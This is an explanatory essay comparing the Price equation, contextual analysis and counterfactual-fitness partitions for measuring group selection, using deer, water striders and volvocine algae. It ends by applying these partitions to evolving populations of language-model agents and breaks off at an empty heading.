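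The by-product is therefore a false positive only for someone who uses the between-group term as a test for group effects. Gardner does not use it that way, so the overcounting objection does not show that he is wrong about the deer. It does apply to anyone who concludes from a positive between-group term alone that living in groups helped the trait to spread.

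## Can population data alone settle which reading is right?

The deer example assumes that herds have no effect on their members. A biologist studying real deer would have only a record of which deer lived in which herd, how fast each one was and how many offspring it left. The biologist could use that record to calculate both terms of the Price equation and both coefficients of contextual analysis. But two different causal processes can produce the same record, and then no calculation from it can show which process occurred.

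### What the terms assume about causes

Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the terms of a Price partition have no causal meaning until someone specifies a causal model, a set of claims about which variables influence which. In one of their group models, only an individual's own trait influences its fitness, while in another the group average does too. The between-group term can have the same value in either case, so it cannot show which model is true.

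They compare the equation to sorting the money in a purse. Anyone can divide it into coins and notes by looking, but finding out how much came from each source requires knowing how it got there.

Okasha and Otsuka measure a cause's contribution by asking what would have happened without it if everything else had stayed the same. Suppose half of a population has trait 1 and half has trait 0, with relative fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.5. Mutation removes trait 1 from one in five offspring of parents that have it. The share of trait 1 then rises by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. Without mutation it would have risen by 0.25, so mutation made a difference of −0.15. Without differences in fitness it would have fallen by 0.1, so selection made a difference of +0.2.

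These two differences add up to 0.05, but the actual change was 0.1 because the causes interact. Selection increases the number of offspring that mutation can affect. The two terms of Price's full equation, 0.25 for selection and −0.15 for transmission, add up to 0.1, but the selection term is larger than the difference that selection made.

Even this calculation assumes that removing the fitness differences would leave the mutation rate unchanged. Okasha and Otsuka describe a model in which that assumption fails. A gene increases fertility but also makes its carriers move to a region with high radiation, which lowers their survival and causes mutations in their offspring. The move affects both fitness and transmission, so none of the terms isolates a single process. They therefore recommend choosing a model first, as a testable hypothesis, and treating the terms as estimates of its parameters.

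Their warning matters because many authors use such partitions to explain causes. Martins and Nomura classified their 94 studies by their main purpose in decomposing selection, fitness or evolutionary change. They placed 78 in a tradition concerned with adaptation, one concerned with evolutionary change, or both. Of these 78, 46 used a decomposition chiefly to identify causes and only 5 chiefly for accounting (measuring or translating components). Another 11 compared methods, 2 had mixed purposes and 14 used no decomposition. Causal uses were about equally common in the two traditions (15 of 27 studies and 20 of 33). Of the 16 studies that fitted neither tradition, 14 mainly compared or criticised methods.

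A decomposition can identify causes if its author also defends the necessary assumptions, so these counts don't show that 46 studies made a mistake. The review's single coder may have misplaced some studies, since it can be hard to tell whether a paper diagnoses components of selection or explains what caused them. The search covered only titles and keywords and required a word beginning with "model", so it probably missed many field studies. Still, accounting would be the more common purpose only if a good number of the 46 were in the wrong category.

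### Two causal models for the same fitness data

Thies and Watson, in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021), trace the disagreement between the Price equation and contextual analysis to two different causal models. Both start from the same rule for fitness:

w = a + bz + cZ

Apart from the constant a, each model divides fitness into a part that belongs to the individual and a part that every member of the group shares:

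| Model | Individual part | Group part |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual analysis | bz | cZ |
| Price equation | b(z − Z) | (b + c)Z |

The two parts add up to bz + cZ in both rows, so the models predict the same fitness for every individual. In the first model, a trait has the same individual effect in every group. In the second, the individual effect depends on how far an individual's trait is above or below its group's average. These deviations cancel out within each group, so whatever one member gains through the individual part, others lose. Thies and Watson interpret this as competition inside the group. Heisler and Damuth had already noted that one could regress fitness on z − Z and Z, and discussed when this would suit the causes at work.

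In the herds (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), where z is 1 for a fast deer and 0 for a slow one, fast deer have 3 offspring and slow deer have 1. One explanation is that predators chase deer individually and catch the slow ones more often. Another is that fast herds reach better pasture, which raises a herd's average to 1 + 2Z offspring, where Z is the herd's average z. The deer then compete for the grass, so each has 2(z − Z) more offspring than the herd's average. On this second explanation, a fast deer has 2.5 + 0.5 offspring in the first herd and 1.5 + 1.5 in the second. Both totals are 3, the same as on the first explanation.

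Moving deer between herds wouldn't show which explanation is right. A fast deer that joined the slower herd would have worse pasture but weaker competitors, and it would still have 3 offspring. On both explanations, β2 is zero and herd membership makes no overall difference to a deer of a given speed. But on the second explanation, the herds affect their members in two ways that cancel out, and the between-group term of the Price equation measures one of them.

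This complicates the group-effect reading, which depends on whether membership makes a difference to an individual whose own traits stay the same. In the case of pasture and competition, membership makes no difference overall, but it does make a difference through each of the two processes. So a supporter of that reading has to say whether the overall effect or the separate effects count.

For the deer, the second explanation requires a coincidence, because better pasture and stronger competition must offset each other exactly, so most biologists would reasonably prefer the first. But that preference rests on a judgement about which causes are likely, not on the offspring numbers. If c is not zero, the second explanation needs no coincidence. Both models are compatible with any values of b and c, so finding a group effect does not determine how much of the change to attribute to it.

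### Blocking one of the pathways

Thies and Watson propose an experiment that blocks the process by which a group's average trait affects the success of the whole group, while leaving any competition inside the group intact. For the deer, one could give both herds equally good pasture and make sure that they had the same total amount of grass per deer. If only predators matter, this changes nothing. If the deer compete for grass, both herds should now average 2 offspring, but individual deer would still do better among slower companions:

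| Deer | Offspring before | After, if only predators matter | After, if herd members compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, first herd | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Slow, first herd | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fast, second herd | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Slow, second herd | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

A result like the one in the third column would favour contextual analysis, because a deer's fitness would depend only on its own speed; one like that in the last column would favour the Price partition.

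Thies and Watson apply this idea to a 2010 study of water striders by Eldakar and colleagues, which also used contextual analysis. Females tend to leave patches of water where males harass them, and their departure lowers the fitness of all the males there. The proposed intervention is to stop females from moving between patches. If a male's fitness then depends only on his own aggression, contextual analysis fits the process. If equally aggressive males still do worse among more aggressive rivals, they are probably competing for the same females, and the Price partition fits better. Thies and Watson find competition somewhat more plausible.

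The two models also predict different numbers of offspring per patch when females cannot leave. Patches with more aggressive males should produce more offspring if aggression has a fixed individual benefit, but all patches should produce the same number if males only divide up the matings. Measuring each patch's total offspring as well as individual fitness would help distinguish the models.

The experiment works only if it blocks every route by which the group average affects the whole group. Harassment might also reduce the number of eggs laid by females who stay. Males would then still do worse in aggressive patches even without competing with each other, and an investigator could mistake this remaining group effect for competition. Measuring patch output would help here too, because it should still be lower in aggressive patches if harassment reduces egg numbers.

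Genes inside organisms are a clearer case. In Okasha's first example, an A leaves the same number of copies whatever its partner. If an intervention made all organisms pass on equally many copies without changing the bias in inheritance, this would become his second example, where an A does better when paired with a B, as the Price model predicts. Thies and Watson explain that alleles in the same organism compete for a share of its copies, which is why the Price partition seems right for genes even though contextual analysis seems right for Williams's deer.

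Thies and Watson don't claim that such experiments are always feasible. They also call both causal structures "highly contrived" and accept that neither may fit a particular population. For example, fitness could depend partly on an individual's own trait and partly on its rank in the group, so a result halfway between the two predictions would not be surprising.

An experiment of this kind can show which partition matches the actual causes, but it cannot refute Gardner's definition of group selection, which covers the deer even if only predators matter. The result would help show what the term measures in that population, and therefore whether it helps explain why speed spread.

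### When individual and group traits interact

Both models assume that the effects of the individual trait and the group average add together. Earnshaw argues that when the trait and the average interact, there may be no fact about how much of the selection belongs to each level. If that is right, even a complete description of the causes would not settle how to divide the change between the levels.

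Suppose that speed helps a deer only if its companions are also fast enough to keep the herd together, so that a deer has 1 + 4zZ offspring. In the herds (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), a fast deer has 4 offspring in the first herd and 2 in the second, and a slow deer has 1 in either. The covariance between offspring number and speed is 0.625. (Dividing it by the average of 2.25 offspring gives the rise in the share of fast deer, 0.28.)

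How much of the 0.625 comes from a deer's own speed? Speed is worth nothing in a herd with an average near 0, 2 offspring in a herd with an average of 0.5, and 4 in one with an average of 1. The effect of the herd's average similarly depends on how fast the deer is. To separate the two effects, one needs a reference value r for both the trait and the group average. The product can then be written as

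4zZ = 4rz + 4rZ + 4(z − r)(Z − r) − 4r²

The first term on the right is the effect of own speed in a herd with average r, and the second is the effect of the herd's average on a deer with speed r. The third is what the two do jointly, and the last is a constant. This equation is true for any r, but the covariance divides up differently:

| Reference value r | Own speed | Herd's average speed | Joint effect |
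|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.625 |

Every row describes the same deer with the same offspring. Contextual analysis happens to give the middle row, attributing 20% of the change to groups, while the Price equation attributes 40%. The population average, 0.5, is arguably the natural reference, but selection changes that average, so the division between levels would change from one generation to the next even if the rule for fitness stayed the same.

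The example supports Earnshaw, but his conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Fast deer still definitely do better in the first herd, and what would happen if all herds had the same average speed is also definite. Only the shares are undefined until someone chooses a reference. When fitness depends only on individual traits, there is no product of z and Z, so the choice of reference makes no difference. The indeterminacy therefore does not support counting the by-product as a group effect.

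### A separate factor for each group

In 2016, Bourrat proposed replacing contextual analysis with a hierarchical linear model. His main objection to contextual analysis started from the principle that the same causes should always have the same effects. He describes a population in which all groups have the same output, and two of them have the same average trait but different members. An individual of one type has 4 offspring in the first of these two groups, while another of the same type has 5 in the second. Both individuals have the same values of z and Z, so if these were the only causes of fitness, they should have the same number of offspring.

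Bourrat infers that some further property of the groups must matter, and adds it to the regression as V:

w = a + dV + β1z + β2Z + e

The number d is the effect of V on fitness. V is the same for all members of a group, and may be correlated with the group's average trait. If it represents the amount of food in each herd's territory, for example, the model can separate the effect of food from that of the herd's speed. With this extra factor, the change due to selection and V together is

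d · Cov(V, z) + β1 · Var(z) + β2 · Var(Z)

V could be a property of the group's composition, such as how much its members differ, or something outside the group, such as food. Bourrat notes that if V is external, natural selection is not the only cause of the differences in offspring number. So the data can show that z and Z leave something out, but can't identify what it is.

When fitness is a linear function of an individual's own trait and depends on nothing else, V adds nothing to the prediction and the model reduces to contextual analysis. β2 is then zero, so the model correctly finds no group effect. When fitness is a nonlinear function of the trait, however, the model can find a group effect that isn't there. In the population where individuals have z² offspring, the slope within groups is 1.8. If every group has its own constant, the best-fitting values for the groups (0, 1), (0,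 2) and (2, 2) are −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. These apparent group differences arise only because the model leaves out the square of the individual trait.

### Levels that can vary separately

In his 2024 paper on independence, Bourrat argues that a good fit is not enough to show two levels of selection. It should also be possible to change the strength of selection at one level without changing it at the other. He accepts that a group's properties always depend on those of its members, so he requires only that such a change be possible while that dependence holds.

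His test case has two groups of two, with traits (1, 2) and (2, 3), in which each individual has as many offspring as its trait value. The slope of relative fitness on the trait is 0.5 both within each group and between the groups. He then lowers the trait of one member of the second group from 2 to 1 but keeps its offspring number at 2. The slope within that group falls to 0.25, as intended, but the slope between groups rises to 1, so the Price equation fails the test.

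Contextual analysis fails a similar test. Bourrat keeps the same traits but sets offspring number equal to an individual's own trait plus its group's average, so β1 and β2 are both 0.25. When he makes the same change to one individual's trait without changing any offspring numbers, β1 falls to 0.15 and β2 rises to 0.85. Changing an individual's offspring number instead also alters both strengths, in both the Price equation and contextual analysis.

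This test seems too strict for contextual analysis. Bourrat changes a trait but does not let fitness respond, so the new data no longer follow the rule he started with. If they did, one extra unit of either the individual trait or the group average would still add 1 offspring. One could also double the effect of the individual trait, say by introducing more predators, without changing the effect of the group average. In the Price model, the corresponding effects are b within groups and b + c between them, so changing b alone changes both. The objection is therefore stronger against the Price terms than against β1 and β2.

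Bourrat's alternative is to divide the trait itself. He writes z = α + γ, where α is the value an individual's trait would have in isolation and γ is the difference that living in its group makes to the trait. The change due to selection is then

Cov(w, z) = Cov(w, α) + Cov(w, γ)

Bourrat interprets the first term as selection on individuals and the second as selection on groups. In his example, changing one individual's trait α from 1 to 0 reduces the strength of individual selection from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves that of group selection at 1. But group selection stays unchanged only if the intervention is on the trait. If the same individual had 3 offspring instead of 2, the strength of individual selection would become 0.44 and that of group selection 1.33. Bourrat prefers to intervene on traits because they come before fitness in the causal chain.

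In this example, each individual's number of offspring equals its trait value, so fitness depends only on individual traits. Of the total covariance of 0.25, the Price equation attributes 0.125 to groups, contextual analysis attributes none, and Bourrat's partition attributes 0.0625. Bourrat assumes that living in the second group adds 1 to each member's trait, while living in the first adds only 0.5. Groups therefore affect fitness by changing their members' traits, so his figure isn't a by-product in the usual sense.

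For example, if deer ran faster because they had to keep up with their herd, this partition could show group selection for speed, even though two equally fast deer would always be equally fit. If deer are just as fast on their own, γ is zero and so is the group term. The partition therefore measures something different from contextual analysis, which estimates how the group affects the fitness of individuals whose traits are already given.

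Bourrat also offers a version that splits fitness, rather than the trait, into what an individual would achieve in isolation and the difference its group makes. For Williams's deer, that difference is zero. It would be zero even if the relationship between the trait and fitness were curved, because the calculation compares each deer's fitness in its herd with its fitness alone, without fitting a line. This version fails Bourrat's test of independence, because changing one individual's output alters everyone's relative fitness, but it measures the group effect more directly than the version that passes.

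## How can the by-product be measured when all members of a group are alike?

In Sober's two herds of zebras, one all fast and the other all slow, the between-group term of the Price equation contains the whole change, whether or not the herds affect their members.

Contextual analysis fails differently, because in a uniform group every individual's trait z equals the group average Z. The regression becomes w = a + (β1 + β2)z + e, and the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients. Suppose three uniform groups of equal size have traits 1, 2 and 3, and their members have 1, 2 and 6 offspring each. The slope of relative fitness on the trait is 0.83. The data fit equally well if β1 is 0.83 and β2 is 0, if β1 is 0 and β2 is 0.83, or if β1 is 5 and β2 is −4.17. Adding more uniform groups would not help, and neither would the neighbour approach, since an individual's neighbours have the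 same trait as it does.

Groups whose members are all alike are common in nature. Shelton and Michod encountered the problem in the volvocine algae, green algae that range from single cells to *Volvox*, whose colonies contain about 2,000 cells. A single-celled volvocine alga may grow to eight times its original size and then divide three times in quick succession, producing eight daughters. If the daughters stay together for a while, they form a colony of cells that are genetically identical except for new mutations. Shelton and Michod therefore treat the small colonies of genera such as *Tetrabaena* as uniform and ignore selection within them.

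### Comparing a cell in a colony with the same cell alone

In *Group Selection and Group Adaptation During a Major Evolutionary Transition* (2014), Shelton and Michod introduced counterfactual fitness to solve this problem. It is the fitness a cell with the same traits would have outside its group, either in a population of single cells or in a pseudo-group. A record of groups, traits and offspring does not contain this information. If colonies make no difference, a cell's counterfactual fitness equals its realised fitness, the fitness it has in its colony.

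Let w be relative realised fitness and Ω relative counterfactual fitness, each divided by its own average. Since w is the sum of w − Ω and Ω, the change due to selection splits into two parts:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(w − Ω, z) + Cov(Ω, z)

The last term is the change that would occur without groups. When the members of each group are alike, the Price equation includes this change in the between-group term, so it is the by-product. The other term on the right is the change that depends on living in groups.

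Suppose that members of the three uniform groups would have 1, 2 and 3 offspring if they lived alone:

| Trait | Offspring alone | Offspring in group | Relative fitness alone (Ω) | Relative fitness in group (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

The covariance of w and z is 0.556, and the Price equation attributes all of this change to groups. But the covariance of Ω and z is 0.333, so 60% of the change would have happened without groups. The remaining 0.222, or 40%, is specific to them.

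The solitary figures are essential here because the realised numbers alone could equally be explained by fitness that rises along a curve, with no effect of groups.

The group-specific part also shrinks smoothly as the group effect shrinks. If the members of the third group had 3.03 offspring instead of 6, the group-specific part would be about 1% of the total.

The result depends on how fitness is scaled. Shelton and Michod (2020) write the partition in absolute fitness and divide both covariances by the *realised* average, which they treat as a minor difference in notation. In this example the realised average is 3 and the solitary average is 2, and the change of scale reverses the proportions, so that 0.222 counts as independent of groups and 0.333 as specific to them. Relative fitness seems the better choice, because Cov(Ω, z) equals the change that would occur in a solitary population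 only when fitness is relative. If living in groups simply doubled everyone's number of offspring, the trait would spread just as it does among solitary individuals. The group-specific part would then correctly be zero with relative fitness, but half of the change with absolute fitness.

### How colonies can make cells worse at living alone

The trait in the algae model is a cell's allocation to growth, g. A cell with a higher g grows faster but is more likely to die, so an intermediate value is best for single cells. Shelton and Michod then let the daughter cells stay together after division. In one version of the model, the colonies have no effect on their cells. In another, cells in larger colonies have lower mortality. A cell that grows more before dividing leaves more daughters, so a high g is more advantageous in these colonies than for single cells.

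They compare this group effect to Sober's example of lions that choose which herd of zebras to attack by its average speed. A zebra in a fast herd is then safer because of the herd. If the lions chased zebras one at a time, only a zebra's own speed would protect it.

For example, suppose that half the colonies have a g of 2 and half a g of 3, in arbitrary units. Living alone, cells with a g of 2 would have 3 offspring and cells with a g of 3 would have only 2, because a g of 3 is above the best value for a single cell. In colonies they have 3.5 and 4. Average g rises by 0.033 in one generation, but in a solitary population it would have fallen by 0.1, so the change specific to groups is +0.133. As the higher g spreads, cells in colonies have more offspring on average, though the same cells would have fewer if they lived alone.

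Shelton and Michod use this decline to track an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which a group of individuals becomes a new kind of individual, such as a multicellular organism. They assume that only group selection can make cells worse at living alone. Michod (2022), in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, restricts this assumption to models without genetic drift (random changes in gene frequency), pleiotropy (genes that affect several traits) or epistasis (genes that alter one another's effects).

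Even with these restrictions, the assumption seems safe only for uniform groups. In a mixed group, a cell might stop making a costly enzyme and use what leaks from its neighbours. It could then outgrow them, although it would starve alone. Selection within the group, rather than between groups, would have lowered its solitary fitness.

### Three kinds of selection

"Individual selection" usually means that some members of a group do better than others, which cannot happen in a uniform group. But in the example with three groups, 60% of the change would still happen if every individual lived alone. Shelton and Michod call this *global* individual selection, to distinguish it from selection within groups. Selection specific to groups is a third kind.

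Critics of the Price reading wanted to separate global individual selection from group selection in Williams's deer. If one extends Shelton and Michod's partition to the mixed herds (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), the whole between-group term of 0.0625 is global individual selection, and no part of it is specific to groups.

But the three kinds are not separate causes. Fast deer do better than slow deer in their own herd because they escape predators, and they would do better in a population without herds for the same reason. All 0.25 of the change would happen without herds, so one could call all of it global individual selection. Shelton and Michod apply their formula only to uniform groups, and acknowledge that it is unclear what the distinction between global and within-group selection means in mixed groups.

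Shelton and Michod raise the difficulty with a model of cells that either cooperate or "defect" by dividing faster and contributing nothing to the colony. Defectors win inside a colony because they divide faster, and they would win without a colony for the same reason. Shelton and Michod suggest that the two kinds of individual selection may therefore be unable to oppose each other. The cell that lives on its neighbours' enzyme looks like a counterexample, because selection within the group favours it and global individual selection would remove it. If it is one, the distinction is worth keeping for mixed groups, though it needs a clearer definition there.

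### What counts as living alone?

The fitness of an individual outside its group depends on the conditions it would meet there. In one pond, fast growth might help single cells, while in another it might expose them to predators. The same three groups, with the same 1, 2 and 6 offspring, then give different results:

| Offspring alone, for traits 1, 2 and 3 | Change without groups | Change specific to groups |
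|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.556 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −0.333 | 0.889 |

Nothing in the record of the groups themselves shows which row is right.

It can also be unclear what an individual would do alone. In the earlier population of ten, an altruist gives up 2 of its baseline of 3 offspring. If it gave these up even with nobody to help, a solitary altruist would have 1 offspring and a solitary non-altruist 3. The share of altruists would fall by 0.25 without groups, whereas it rises by 0.03 with them, so groups would account for +0.28. But an animal that gives alarm calls may never call when it is alone. If altruists likewise gave up nothing when alone, there would be no individual selection against altruism without groups, and groups would account for only +0.03.

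Biologists can sometimes create solitary conditions in the laboratory. Takacs, Doulcier and Bourrat (2023), in *From Fitness-Centered to Trait-Centered Explanations*, give the example of *Pseudomonas* bacteria, which form mats on the surface of a liquid. Shaking the beaker prevents mats from forming, so researchers can measure how fast the separated cells grow. However, this measures a cell's fitness in a shaken beaker. If shaking also changes other conditions, such as the oxygen supply, a comparison with cells in a mat combines that effect with the effect of leaving the mat.

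Takacs and colleagues also present a dilemma for anyone who compares the two fitnesses. Fitness is usually an expectation over all the environments an organism may meet in the long run. If these include solitary life, each kind of cell has only one fitness, and the supposed difference disappears. If they don't, the two fitnesses come from environments with different selection pressures, so one would expect them to differ even if no new kind of individual had evolved.

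The dilemma is serious for a theory of how organisms originate, but less serious for measuring the by-product. A group effect is a difference between an individual's fitness in its group and its fitness elsewhere, so an experimenter has to compare two environments. These should differ only in group membership, or at least any other differences should have little effect on the trait's success. The table shows how large the error can be when other differences have a substantial effect.

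Takacs and colleagues also describe false positives, in which counterfactual and realised fitness differ without there being a new kind of individual. In a population of organisms that help their neighbours, isolating one lowers its fitness, even if observers drew the "group" boundaries by convention. When tidal pools trap cells, those that grow too fast may exhaust a pool and die together. Selection then favours slow growth, which would be a disadvantage in open water.

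These results are false positives only if the aim is to detect a new individual. In both cases the cells or organisms affect one another, so the partition correctly shows more than a by-product. However, the example of the neighbours shows that such a result does not establish where one group ends and another begins.

### Cells that cannot live alone

In *Volvox carteri*, some cells swim but never divide, while a few others divide but have no flagella. In models by Michod and colleagues, a group's fitness is its cells' total viability (capacity to survive) multiplied by their total fecundity (capacity to reproduce). Suppose an unspecialised cell scores 0.4 on both. Its fitness alone is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and a pair of such cells has a fitness of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A pair of specialists, one scoring 1 and 0 and the other 0 and 1, has a fitness of 1 × 1 = 1, although each specialist alone has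 a fitness of zero.

In 2005 Michod described this as a transfer of fitness from cells to the organism, which left the cells with none. Godfrey-Smith objected that this was a metaphor, because cells that specialise in reproduction are alive and many of the other cells divide. Bourrat (2015) developed the objection in *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, arguing that Michod had confused a cell's own survival and reproduction with its contribution to the organism's survival and reproduction.

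Shelton and Michod reply that they never meant the fitness of cells inside the organism. The 2006 paper that presents the model says a specialised cell *would* have low fitness by itself. They concede that the 2005 article caused confusion by leaving out the "would".

This reply answers the charge that the model treats living cells as if they had no fitness, but Bourrat had also considered the counterfactual reading. He grants that this reading may be useful in some explanations but denies that it can play a causal role, because the cells are almost always in a group. He points out that your fitness is not zero just because you would have had no offspring if nobody had fed you as a baby.

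Bourrat is right that a situation that never occurs cannot cause anything. But the partition needs counterfactual fitness only as a baseline. A drug trial likewise estimates what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug, but that doesn't make the absence of the drug a cause of their recovery.

He argues more broadly, in *Levels of selection are artefacts of different fitness temporal measures*, that selection on groups is a by-product of individual selection when one measures both in the same environment and over the same period. Shelton and Michod accept that a uniform group and its cells have the same fitness. Their partition compares a cell in a group with the same cell outside it, so it does not require two different fitnesses inside the group.

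The critics have a stronger case on what explains the transition. Doulcier, Hammerschmidt and Bourrat (2022), in *Group transformation*, accept that counterfactual fitness is a reasonable way to decide whether a transition has occurred, but point out that it does not identify the mechanism. They would explain the decline in solitary fitness by trade-offs between traits, since a cell that invests in what helps it inside a colony has less to invest in what it would need alone. Michod agrees that "transfer" may wrongly suggest a fixed quantity moving between levels, but still finds the word apt for altruism, which lowers the cell's fitness and benefits the group.

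The partition also fails when no cell can live alone. If every cell's solitary fitness is zero, the average is zero too, and calculating relative counterfactual fitness would mean dividing by zero. Dividing by the realised average fitness instead avoids this, but then the whole change counts as specific to groups, as in the Price equation. Suppose a mutation makes every cell of a *Volvox* colony better at photosynthesis. It could help each cell directly, without any interaction between cells, but the calculated by-product would be zero because the cells would die alone with or without the mutation.

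*Plasticity and the evolution of group-level regulation of cellular differentiation*, another study of volvocine algae, defines a true group-level trait as one that arises from interactions among cells during development and cannot be defined in terms of the traits of single cells. This definition does not use solitary fitness, so biologists can apply it to cells that never live alone. Better photosynthesis would count as a cell trait if each cell achieved it independently, but the definition would not measure how much of the change due to selection depended on the colony.

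## What can a between-group term show in data on AI agents?

The Price equation applies to AI agents if some process copies, keeps or deletes variants of an agent at different rates and someone records a trait of each variant. The two-level version also requires that the agents work in teams. An AI agent here is a program in which a language model carries out tasks, often with tools such as a code editor. Variants may differ in their written instructions, code or language model. An agent's fitness is its expected number of copies in the next round, and its trait could be its accuracy or how often it helps a teammate.

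Researchers have begun to study such populations, but as of October 2026 no study seems to have applied the multilevel Price equation or contextual analysis to language-model agents under selection. At least one recent study does infer group selection, but from the effect of group size.

### Selection without teams

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which populations of 20 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, while in the other errors were free but each token (a word or piece of a word) an agent produced cost 1 unit.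 The experimenters removed bankrupt agents and replaced each with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one used by one of the five most profitable agents.

Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where errors cost money and fell from 37% to 10% where tokens cost money. Agents that wrote less made more mistakes (the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82). In Sober's terms, there was selection for short answers and, as a side effect, selection of wrong ones.

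In a third condition, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant, but it may mean that rewording alone tends to make prompts more careful. Such a change belongs to the transmission term in Price's full equation. Without this control, one could mistake it for selection.

These agents had no teams, so there is no between-group term to calculate, though an analyst could easily create one by treating each line of descent as a group. In 8 of the 10 runs of the token market, every agent in the last round descended from a single founding prompt. Descendants of the same prompt probably resemble each other, so an analyst who used these pseudo-groups would be likely to find a good deal of selection between them, although the agents never exchanged a message.

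The opposite limiting case is a population of one group, where the between-group term is zero by definition and all selection is within the group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a game in which a table of players must reach a shared target of contributions or risk a loss. When the population is a single table, selection favours the model that contributes least, because it always finishes ahead of its tablemates. At a risk level of 0.9, tables reach the target in 47% of games if payoffs determine which models play, and in 76% if chance does.

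In larger populations, of about seven or eight agents or more, selection favours a different model at moderate and high risk. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* attributes this to population size rather than group selection. In a small population, an agent can get ahead by making its few rivals worse off, and this advantage fades as the number of rivals grows.

### Group size as evidence of group selection

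Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each have a language model write a strategy for a game. Each user chooses one of three models and gives it either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" instruction. The strategies play 20-round games in randomly formed groups, and each user takes part in four games per generation. Each user may then copy the model and instruction of one other user, chosen at random, and is more likely to do so if that user earned more. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0% (the worst possible total payoff) to 100% (the best).

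| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues describe the high Collective shares in the first and third games as "likely due to group selection". Small groups are more likely to consist entirely of Collective users, and such groups may do much better than others. Willis and colleagues infer this from group size and do not partition the change into between-group and within-group terms.

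One can calculate the partition for a simplified version of the public goods game. In each round a player either keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally. Let z be 1 for a contributor and 0 for anyone else, and Z the share of contributors in the group. A player's payoff is then

1 − z + 2Z

which is already a contextual analysis, with β1 = −1 and β2 = 2 for any group size. Suppose that players always do the same thing and that copying is proportional to payoff. In random groups, the three methods then divide the change as follows on average, in multiples of Var(z):

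| Method | Individual part, groups of 4 | Group part, groups of 4 | Individual part, groups of 64 | Group part, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price equation | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.98 | +0.02 |
| Contextual analysis | −1 | +0.5 | −1 | +0.03 |
| Neighbour approach | −0.5 | 0 | −0.97 | 0 |

Contributing declines in groups of both sizes, but about half as fast in groups of four as in groups of 64. Under the Price equation and contextual analysis, the difference is partly or wholly due to group selection. Under the neighbour approach, it is due to the contributor's own interest, because a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four and only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. Small groups therefore strengthen group selection on two of the three accounts, but they also reduce what an individual loses by contributing, so comparing group sizes can't separate the two effects.

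This simple game also cannot explain why 40% of users remained Collective, since fixed contributors would keep declining. The real strategies respond to what other players did in earlier rounds, which may protect them. Selection was also fairly mild. A user with the lowest possible payoff had only a 73% probability of copying one with the highest, compared with 50% when their payoffs were equal. Mutation turned Collective users into Selfish ones as often as the reverse, so without selection the Collective share would average 50%. The observed 40% therefore looks more like weak selection against the Collective attitude than selection in its favour.

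In the common resource game, the share was 56%, slightly above the baseline. But 84% of users had the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and they were split almost evenly between the two attitudes (43% and 41% of all users). Selection seems to have favoured the model much more than the attitude.

Willis and colleagues also raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, and the Collective share in the public goods game stayed at 40%. They had explained that playing few games preserves the effect of lucky groups, "the signal multi-level selection acts on", and that playing many averages it out. The unchanged share is a sign that their results are robust, as they say, but it is also evidence against lucky groups as the explanation. It isn't evidence against group effects in general, because a player's expected payoff per game doesn't depend on how many games it plays.

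### Evolving teams

Several systems "evolve" teams of agents without selection between teams. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents as the "fundamental unit of evolution". In each round, the program ranks every agent in an archive by its performance on coding tasks multiplied by the square root of its novelty score. The top two agents pool records of their past changes and failures, and each produces a modified version of itself. The best agents solved 71.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software tasks, compared with 56.7% for a system whose agents evolved separately.

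Here the program selects agents one at a time by individual score, and there is only ever one parent group, so there is no other group to compare its fitness with. Pooling experience may well be a real group effect, but it affects how good the offspring are, not how many each parent leaves, so it belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation.

In *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a supervisor agent redesigns a single team as it tries to write faster code for graphics processors. On one task the team went through more than 100 configurations, adding roles such as debugging or combining earlier findings. Cao and colleagues state that their method uses no population. Each version of the team replaces the last, so the Price equation has no differences in copying rate to describe.

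*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) comes closer. Its search keeps an archive of teamwork strategies, and one team member picks a strategy and alters its roles or phases. One could apply the one-level Price equation to these strategies. There would still be no within-team term, because the search copies strategies, and the team members are not variants competing to be copied.

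### Models with groups but little or no interaction

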